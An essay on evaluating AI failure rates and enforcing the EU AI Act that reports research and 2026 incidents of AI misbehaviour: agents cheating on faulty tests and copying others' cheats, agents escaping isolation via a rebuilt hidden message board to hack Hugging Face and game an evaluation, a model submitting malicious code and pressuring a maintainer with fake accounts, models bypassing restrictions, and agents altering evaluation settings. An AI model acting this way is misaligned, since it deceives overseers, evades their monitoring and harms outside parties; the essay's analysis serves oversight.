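Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking the code was faulty. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents based on one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat,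 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

If a single agent cheats 7% of the time, a team of 16 would have a 69% chance of including at least one cheater. If the tests accepted that agent's code, nearly all the teammates who saw it might cheat too. A tester who relied on the single-agent rate would expect only about one cheat (16 × 0.07 ≈ 1.1). Because the agents' failures aren't independent, the average rate for a single agent is of little use for predicting how badly a team can fail.

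Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected". They probably took the example as a method as well as permission. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With no warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2.

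Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. But the cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

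The experiments were limited to programming problems with one faulty test each, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a cheating rate of up to about 3.6% in this setting. The same model cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a perfect result on one test does not rule out cheating on another.

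Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see other agents' graded work. A developer could easily add this to its own tests. It would be much harder to test the combinations that customers assemble, which may include agents from several companies and instructions that no single provider has seen.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose replacing vague judgements of acceptability with a certificate like those in aviation. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, that the system must handle. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was no higher than δ. The test does not require access to the model's internal workings.

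Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The test works like this:

1. Take a picture that the system classifies correctly and make many altered copies of it, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
2. For each copy, record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they do not.
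4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would be confident enough to cause a failure.
5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The method is attractive because the curve lets the tester estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample. The curve is also the method's main weakness. Levy and Perl use aviation's target of 10^-9 failures an hour, and a probability of 10^-9 lies about six standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution. A sample of a few thousand copies can show that the curve fits near the centre, but it gives almost no evidence about the curve's shape that far out.

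The margin in the last step creates another problem. It uses a general result called Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, a margin of t at 99% confidence requires

n ≥ 4.6 ÷ (2 × t²)

With t = 10^-9, n is about 2.3 × 10^18. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could prevent safe systems from being certified. At this target, probably no system could be certified. The method is much more practical for a target such as 1 in 100, which needs only about 23,000 pictures for a margin of the same size.

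Language models are even harder to assess this way. When researchers added random typing errors to prompts, the scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close to the truth, for example 94.44% against 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a rate near 94% but more than a million times larger than the aviation target. The test also covers random variation but not deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models among the problems they leave open.

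The first stage of their proposal is more useful here than the second. If an authority had to publish the acceptable failure rate before anyone ran the test, a company could not choose a limit that its model happened to meet. That would work for a narrow, well-defined failure, such as giving useful answers to a fixed set of requests about weapons, but it would be much harder to state an acceptable rate for everything a chatbot might do.

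### Turning estimates into legal judgements

Gasiola and colleagues, who look at the same problem from the legal side, warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation of risk gives it the lowest classification. For example, a company could estimate the probability of a harm from the share of recorded cases in which it occurred. If it has no record of the harm, the estimate is zero, so the company gains by collecting as little data as possible.

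One cautious alternative they discuss is to use the upper confidence bound. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%, and after 10,000 it is about 0.03%. A company would have to test more to get a lower estimate, which reverses the bad incentive. This would be a simple and worthwhile rule for the AI Office to adopt, although it corrects only for the number of trials, not for unrealistic tests.

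The severity of different harms is hard to express in a common unit. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had transferred unlawfully, but nobody has a price for damage to democracy or free expression. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. Rankings are easier to defend than invented prices, but they can't be used to tell whether ten thousand minor harms are worse than one serious one.

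They also doubt that multiplying probability by severity is always the right way to combine them. Suppose one system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, and another is certain to kill one person a year. The expected number of deaths is the same. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act follows a "severity-first" approach, which would single out the first system because of the harm it could cause and estimate the probability only afterwards. They point to Annex III, whose entries are all uses with potentially severe effects.

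This approach suits rare catastrophes, because testers can describe such an outcome long before they can measure its probability. But almost every highly capable model could contribute to some imaginable catastrophe, so classifying by severity alone would put nearly all of them in the same class. Gasiola and colleagues would also weigh the harm against the benefits of the system's purpose. That is possible for a CV screener, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose whose benefits could be weighed.

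For high-risk systems, Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this using the safety-law principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The provider keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. For example, the provider has to add a filter that costs €1 million and prevents €5 million of expected harm, but not one that costs €100 million and prevents €1 million.

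A similar test for general-purpose models would have a practical advantage, because testers can compare a model with and without a safeguard more easily than they can measure its absolute risk. For instance, Dreadnode's stricter prompt clearly reduced cheating, even if nobody knows how often the same models cheat in ordinary work. But a company could add every reasonable safeguard and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. Teichmann's reading addresses this by treating some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, so someone still has to decide which risks those are. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical limits for harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

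### Margins and safety cases

The safety margins that the Code of Practice requires can be smaller than they look. Take the invented model that completes 42% of simulated attacks, with a margin of 10 percentage points. If that score comes from 100 independent attempts, the standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

A one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors from the measured score, or about 8 points. Chance alone takes up most of the 10-point margin, leaving about 2 points for poor elicitation, better tools after release and everything else. With 1,000 attempts, chance would account for less than 3 points. A regulator should therefore ask how many attempts a score is based on before accepting the margin.

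Safety margins work best for errors whose approximate size is known. They would not have helped a regulator who assumed that GPT-6 Astra would be slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol failed every test in the simulated network and Astra completed nearly all of them. It is also unclear how large a margin to allow for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Developers can try to deal with such uncertainty by writing a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. A developer might claim that its model will not cause a major cyberattack because three safeguards would all have to fail: the model's refusals, a filter on its output and the monitoring of accounts. If each failed once in 100 attempts and the failures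 were independent, an attack would get through once in a million attempts.

Writing the argument down makes its weakest assumption easy to see. If a single disguise defeats all three safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, the true rate is about a thousand times higher than the developer claimed. If someone steals the weights, the filter and the monitoring no longer apply. A reviewer can ask for evidence on each of these points, which is much harder when a company reports only a test score and a conclusion.

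The developer who writes a model's safety case also wants to release the model, and a long document can give false confidence. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had been seriously deficient. The engineers had largely assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Safety cases for AI would need independent reviewers with enough access to look for arguments the developer left out, as well as errors in the ones it made.

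### Regulating under deep uncertainty

Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that multiplying probability by impact works for mechanical parts because engineers can list the ways they fail and measure how reliable they are. But with the most advanced AI models, people may know neither what the harms will be nor how likely they are. Fry calls these "unknown unknowns" and says the word "risk" wrongly suggests that someone can calculate and control them. The word can also make a political choice about whose harms count look like an objective calculation.

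Fry's main example is ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted on Twitter and achieved nothing. This is a weak example of an unknown unknown, since people had imagined such misuse for decades. Vaid's experiments support the argument better. A tester who had measured a 7% cheating rate for one agent would have had little reason to expect the rate to reach 94% after a single change to what the agent could see.

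But other industries also regulate with imperfect estimates. Nobody has measured a failure rate of 10^-9 an hour for an aircraft's flight controls in flight, since that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Levy and Perl explain that aviation standards instead require developers to document and trace every step of software development. They report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main standard. In Fry's example from food safety, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK scored risks quite differently under the same EU rules, but inspectors could still do useful work because scientists understood the bacteria that make people ill.

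This is a good argument against abandoning risk estimates altogether, but the comparison also shows what AI regulators lack. Aircraft engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, whereas a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote. Aviation and food safety also have long records of accidents, and their products change slowly. For AI, the estimates are good enough to rank models, compare safeguards and justify restrictions when a model does badly, but too weak to support a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million.

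A developer can partly make up for this by limiting how many people use a new model at first. Suppose 300,000 trials without a failure have put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000. At 100,000 uses a day, that bound allows one failure a day, compared with 10,000 for a billion uses. After a month without failures, real use has added three million trials, and the bound falls to about 1 in a million. This works only if someone would notice a failure and the developer can still withdraw the model, so it does not suit open-weight models. It also cannot make a harm acceptable if even one occurrence would be too many.

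## Do the rules cover failures before release and inside the company?

Releasing a model gradually does not prevent harm it causes before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Most of the AI Act's duties begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and testing before that point. This exclusion probably ends once a company puts a model to ordinary use internally, but it probably covers a model that the developer is still only testing, even if the test goes badly wrong.

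### The release trigger

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3 defines this as first making the model available on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service, by contrast, includes supplying it for the provider's own use.

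For most products, release is a sensible point for rules to start applying. A lift in its maker's workshop cannot hurt the public, and workplace law protects the engineers who test it. An AI agent can harm people outside the company before release, because its developer may connect it to tools and networks during a test.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Other EU law, such as data protection rules, still applies. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. A trial of a CV screener on real applicants would count as real-world testing. A test in which an agent gets out of a simulated network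 probably would not, since the developer meant the test to stay inside. The case for counting it is somewhat stronger if the developer deliberately connects the agent to the live internet.

### Duties during development

The European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, well before release, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk from then on, with more thorough checks before key decisions. Samwald and colleagues take the same approach in the Code of Practice. Article 55 supports this approach because it refers to risks that may come from developing a model as well as from releasing or using it.

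This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). Suppose a developer decides on 1 February to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in the EU in September. It must notify the Commission by 15 February, even if training has not started. If it has signed the Code, it then has four weeks to finish its safety framework. In July, an agent built on the model deletes another company's files during a test. By then, the AI Office has known about the model for five months, but the developer may have no duty to report the damage.

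One way to reconcile the texts is to apply the duties to a model's whole life, but only if the company eventually releases it. After release, the AI Office could examine how the developer had handled the risks during training and testing. Farrell comes close to this reading in an analysis summarised by The EU AI Act Newsletter, arguing that the Act covers risks from offensive cyber capabilities from pre-training onwards, and gives the AI Office a basis for some oversight if the developer plans to release the model in the EU.

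This reading gives developers a reason to be careful, but the AI Office might only be able to enforce the duties months after an accident. If the developer cancelled the release, even because of the accident, the Office would have no basis for acting at all. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the AI Office had promised to clarify the duties that apply during development, but that the final guidelines give no significant explanation.

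### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code or run experiments. Recital 97 exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat internal use as placing the model on the market if it is essential for such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the Union. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

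The argument for covering internal use more generally has four steps:

1. A company that gives its own staff an AI system puts that system into service, because the definition includes own use.
2. To do useful work, a model nearly always needs tools and an interface, which make it part of a system.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.
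4. The duties for models therefore apply, even though the company has no outside users.

Without this reading, the rules for systems could oddly apply to a company that used a simple sorting program internally, while the most capable model inside the company was exempt.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exception is probably narrow, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the result reaches the market or enters service. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction partly by scale, defining scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exception would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive people so that they can study deception, but not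 an agent that helps build the company's next product. The analogy is imperfect, because some purely scientific projects are enormous, and a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product.

The argument for coverage is fairly convincing for large AI companies, whose internal agents help make what they sell. Its third step is the weakest, because Article 2(1)(a) leaves out "putting into service" for models, presumably on purpose, and a recital cannot add a duty that the articles do not contain. The Act also applies only if there is a connection with the EU, which a European office would provide but an office in California might not.

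| What the company does | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests a new model in a closed environment before anyone uses it | Mostly not, but the company may have to notify the Commission |
| Trains a small model with a dangerous trait purely to study it | No |
| Gives an unreleased model to engineers in Dublin who build a product for EU customers | Probably |
| Uses the same model only in California | Uncertain |
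| Tests a further-trained version of a model already on sale in the EU | Yes, if both versions count as one model, as the Commission believes |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. According to the company's first account, which Nusca (2026) reports in *OpenAI models accidentally compromised Hugging Face*, two models got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an internal evaluation. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that the models reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face alerted the authorities.

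METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than at stealing the answers.

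Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* draws on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees to describe what happened before the break-in. OpenAI had found the message board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the break-in followed. The company's monitoring system had not flagged the agents' activity, which came to light only after about two months, when unusually heavy traffic caused an outage.

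This sequence matters for the law because OpenAI knew that agents were evading their isolation before any of them reached Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), critics asked why the company did not stop the evaluation and pause training then. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also investigated, could not fully answer that question. They had six days on site, and OpenAI limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, excluding the agents' earlier attempts to break out and move across OpenAI's own network.

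### Did the Act apply to the break-in?

Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank cep, believes the break-in probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The duty to report applies to providers of models on the market, but OpenAI had not released this model and the evaluation was internal. The New York Times reported on 27 September that, for the same reason, it was unclear whether the rules covered the case.

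The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the law cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

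Lagodinsky's demand for clarity is reasonable. The Commission's position seems to conflict with its own explanatory page, *Scope and objectives*, which states without qualification that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release. A model also probably cannot enter the market by escaping, because placing it on the market means supplying it to someone for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face.

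A better argument depends on which models were involved. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model as the models involved. MLex and Küsters mention only unreleased models, but Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) calls Sol a flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, Article 2(8) cannot exempt Sol's part in the attack, because the exclusion covers only testing before release.

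The EU rules might cover even the stronger model. If OpenAI had made it by training a released model further, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model that was already on the market. If staff were already using it for everyday work, the argument about internal use would apply. Küsters is probably right about a new model that OpenAI was only testing, but the answer depends on facts that mostly only OpenAI knows. California did not have to resolve these questions of EU law before it sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, and its own law on advanced models expressly addresses some risks from internal use.

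### Incidents with models already on the market

Changing the release trigger would not bring every failed test within the rules. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

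It then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so its answers to moral questions were a poor guide to what it would do during a task. In its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

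Anthropic had announced Mythos 5 in June. If any EU customer had access by July, the exclusion for testing before release no longer applied. But Anthropic would probably still have had no duty to report the incident, because it did not cause serious harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it might have reached everyone who used the software. The tester was a foreign government institute, so Anthropic also depended on the institute to tell it what had happened.

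*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

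In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released long before. If the model does not count as one with systemic risk, the duty to report serious incidents does not apply to it, however serious the harm.

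### What a report would have required

The duty to report under Article 55(1)(c) covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list does not mention hacking, so a company could argue that a break-in that destroyed nothing does not qualify, at least if it involved no personal data.

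The Code is clearer because its five-day deadline applies to any serious cybersecurity breach. If the duty had applied and OpenAI, a signatory, had learned of its models' involvement only on 21 July, the day this became public, its first report to the AI Office would have been due by 26 July. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The first update would have been due by 23 August. If OpenAI had resolved the incident on 31 August, the final report would have been due by 30 October.

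The reports have to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the company's response. The account of the root cause would have been especially useful here, because it would have had to include the message board that Fortune's critics asked about. Outside investigators could not cover everything that happened before the attack, and a company report with the same limits would have left out part of the required chain of events.

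This requires good records. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time the provider notices it, so the Commission wants providers to track such information continuously. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But because the deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took two months to notice the incident, and even a deadline of 15 days after discovery would not have shortened that delay.

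The duty also starts too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's best opportunity to intervene was when it discovered the message board, but nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. No deadline would have started unless the agents' activity already amounted to a serious breach of OpenAI's own security. The same is true of a case from 19 July, described in an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The failure stayed inside OpenAI, but it affected the tests the company uses to decide whether a model is safe.

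The Commission has explained incident reporting in more detail for high-risk systems than for the models in these cases. The draft guidance it published for consultation in September 2025 covers Article 73 and expressly excludes the separate duty in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025).

Other industries require reports before release. Küsters points out that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. EU law on clinical trials is a closer comparison, because a drug in a trial has usually not yet reached the market. The trial's sponsor must report any unexpected serious reaction that the drug may have caused. The deadline is seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise. Unlike Hugging Face, however, patients in a trial have agreed to take part.

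### The Commission's questions

Because companies had no clear duty to report, the Commission had to ask them for information. It sent its first requests in August to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. By early September it was also in contact with the companies involved in the incidents and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Around the same time, another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models came to light. This one targeted a German website, so the connection with the EU was no longer hypothetical.

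In the autumn, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Act's scientific panel, whose members the European Commission appointed in June 2026, met the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen on 9 October. Since then, the panel has contributed questions to the office's requests, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

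Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also wants information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This is a good question because companies cannot report incidents they cannot detect. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have published the companies' answers or decided whether either had broken the Act.

Most of these questions cover what a serious-incident report should already contain. The panel met on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the AI Office was still gathering basic facts long after the five-day deadline would have passed. But the office asked about all breaches of containment, which is broader than a single report would have been, so it may also learn about failures that harmed nobody.

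Küsters suggests using the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release. The Code would be quickest, but it would not bind companies that have not signed it. Guidance could explain when testing ends and internal use begins, but it could not create a duty for activities that Article 2(8) excludes. Legislators would have to amend the Act to create one. They could still exclude ordinary research but require a developer to report whenever a model under test gains access to someone else's systems in the EU, even if the model has not been released and no serious harm has occurred.

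## Can regulators check what developers tell them?

Wider reporting duties would still leave the AI Office relying on what companies report. It also relies on developers for the figures used to decide whether a model has systemic risk, because they count the training compute and run most of the tests. Since 2 August 2026 the office has had strong legal powers to check this information. It can probably check test results fairly well and training compute roughly, but it has few staff for either, and it will struggle to discover what a developer has left out.

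### What the AI Office may do

The powers are in four short provisions, whose wording is on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages. Each power requires different technical work:

| Power | Legal condition | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission needs them to assess compliance | Knowing which logs and test settings to ask for, and noticing gaps in the answers |
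| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The provider's information is insufficient, or the office is investigating systemic risk | Building tests and getting the model's best performance |
| Demand access to a model (Article 92) | The access serves an evaluation | Deciding how deep the access must go, and keeping it secure |
| Order a provider to meet the basic duties (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate | Comparing the provider's documents with the model |
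| Order safeguards against a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern | Choosing a safeguard and retesting the model with it |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate | Tracing the products and copies that contain the model |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Preserving evidence that will convince a court |

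An order for safeguards therefore depends on an evaluation, which may take months. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission still needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, for example by skipping its hacking tests, so it probably could not issue such an order against a developer that followed every rule and still built a dangerous model.

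The same regulation goes much further on access than the Act, which mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights and the computers that run it, and for any access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider stop logging what the testers do. This safeguard matters because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them well.

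Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same limit for all breaches, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

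Regulators' powers do not yet apply in full to every model. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to an overview on the Future of Life Institute's EU AI Act website.

### The first requests

The AI Office began with its mildest power. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that its letters of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

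Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays a report by the news outlet Euractiv that distinguishes two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including the duty to summarise their training content. Selected developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

- how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
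- what access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that not every developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

These questions are a sensible start, and a well-run company should already have documents that answer most of them. But the answers are again the company's own account. OpenAI had a monitoring system before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system did not flag them, and a written description of it would hardly have revealed that weakness.

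### Staff and outside experts

Stan put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people in late July 2026, and other reports put it at about 40. The chairs of the Code of Practice assumed that the safety chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers. With 15 providers, the unit would have between two and three people for each, which is very few to read the reports, run independent tests and prepare legal cases.

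The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of those built into very large platforms and search engines. Its staff must therefore supervise many chatbots as well as the models behind them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism in Brussels of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission is recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so others may dispute the number, but it is hard to argue that 36 is enough.

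The office can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems, as lead scientific adviser. He will support the testing and evaluation of models.

The Commission presented the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and their expertise includes measuring compute. Members include Bengio and Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Hobbhahn and Pacchiardi, who worked on the proposals for measuring capabilities and modifications. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission, so the panel provides expertise more than full-time labour.

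The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

An alert could be especially useful for a dangerous model below the compute threshold, whose provider may never have notified anyone. But the panel needs evidence to issue an alert. It can ask the Commission to request information from the provider, though it must substantiate that request. Alerts will probably work best for open-weight models, which panel members can download and test without anyone's permission.

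### Why standards matter

Checking is much easier when everyone measures things the same way. In EU product law, these shared methods come largely from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The manufacturer knows what to do, and an inspector has something definite to check.

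A standard for general-purpose models could specify how to count the compute used in reinforcement learning, or which test settings a company has to record. The AI Office could then compare two companies' figures without first working out how each company produced them.

The European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The only harmonised standard available by then was on quality management, and it covers how a provider of AI systems organises its work. The Code of Practice is not a full substitute for a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

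The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the first appeared 41 months later. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce the first standard for general-purpose models in June 2030. A list of specific tests would be badly out of date by then. Standards for counting operations and recording test conditions would last longer, so the Commission should probably ask for those first.

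### The complaint about self-declaration

In November 2026 three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, and they ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

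The complaint is largely justified. The Commission can fine a provider for giving misleading information, but the threat deters a dishonest company only if it might be caught. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion considers hiding a bad test result. The maximum fine is €600 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which may be less than the company would earn by releasing the model a month earlier. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would raise the expected fine as much as multiplying the maximum by ten.

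Self-declaration is normal in product law, and no regulator could repeat all of a developer's work. The AI Office needs to check enough claims, and choose them unpredictably enough, that a developer who makes a false one runs a serious risk of being caught.

### Checking the compute figure

Suppose a developer declares that it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25. Its invoices from a cloud company show that it rented 10,000 H100 chips for 40 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so together they could have performed at most

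10,000 × 10^15 × 40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25

If the chips ran at a typical 40% of top speed, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The developer's figure would require an average of only 26%.

The two totals differ by a factor of about 1.5, but that does not prove that the developer lied. Some of the chips may have been idle or run experiments that the developer abandoned, and the usual methods of estimating compute differ by almost as much on average. The AI Office would have to ask for the training logs, which record how many tokens the model processed, and recalculate the total from them.

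This check is ready to use when a developer rents its chips, because cloud companies already keep detailed records for billing. It is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, because no independent seller has records that could confirm the figure. Article 91 also covers only requests to the model's provider, so the office can ask the developer for copies of its invoices but can't use the article to demand the originals from the cloud company.

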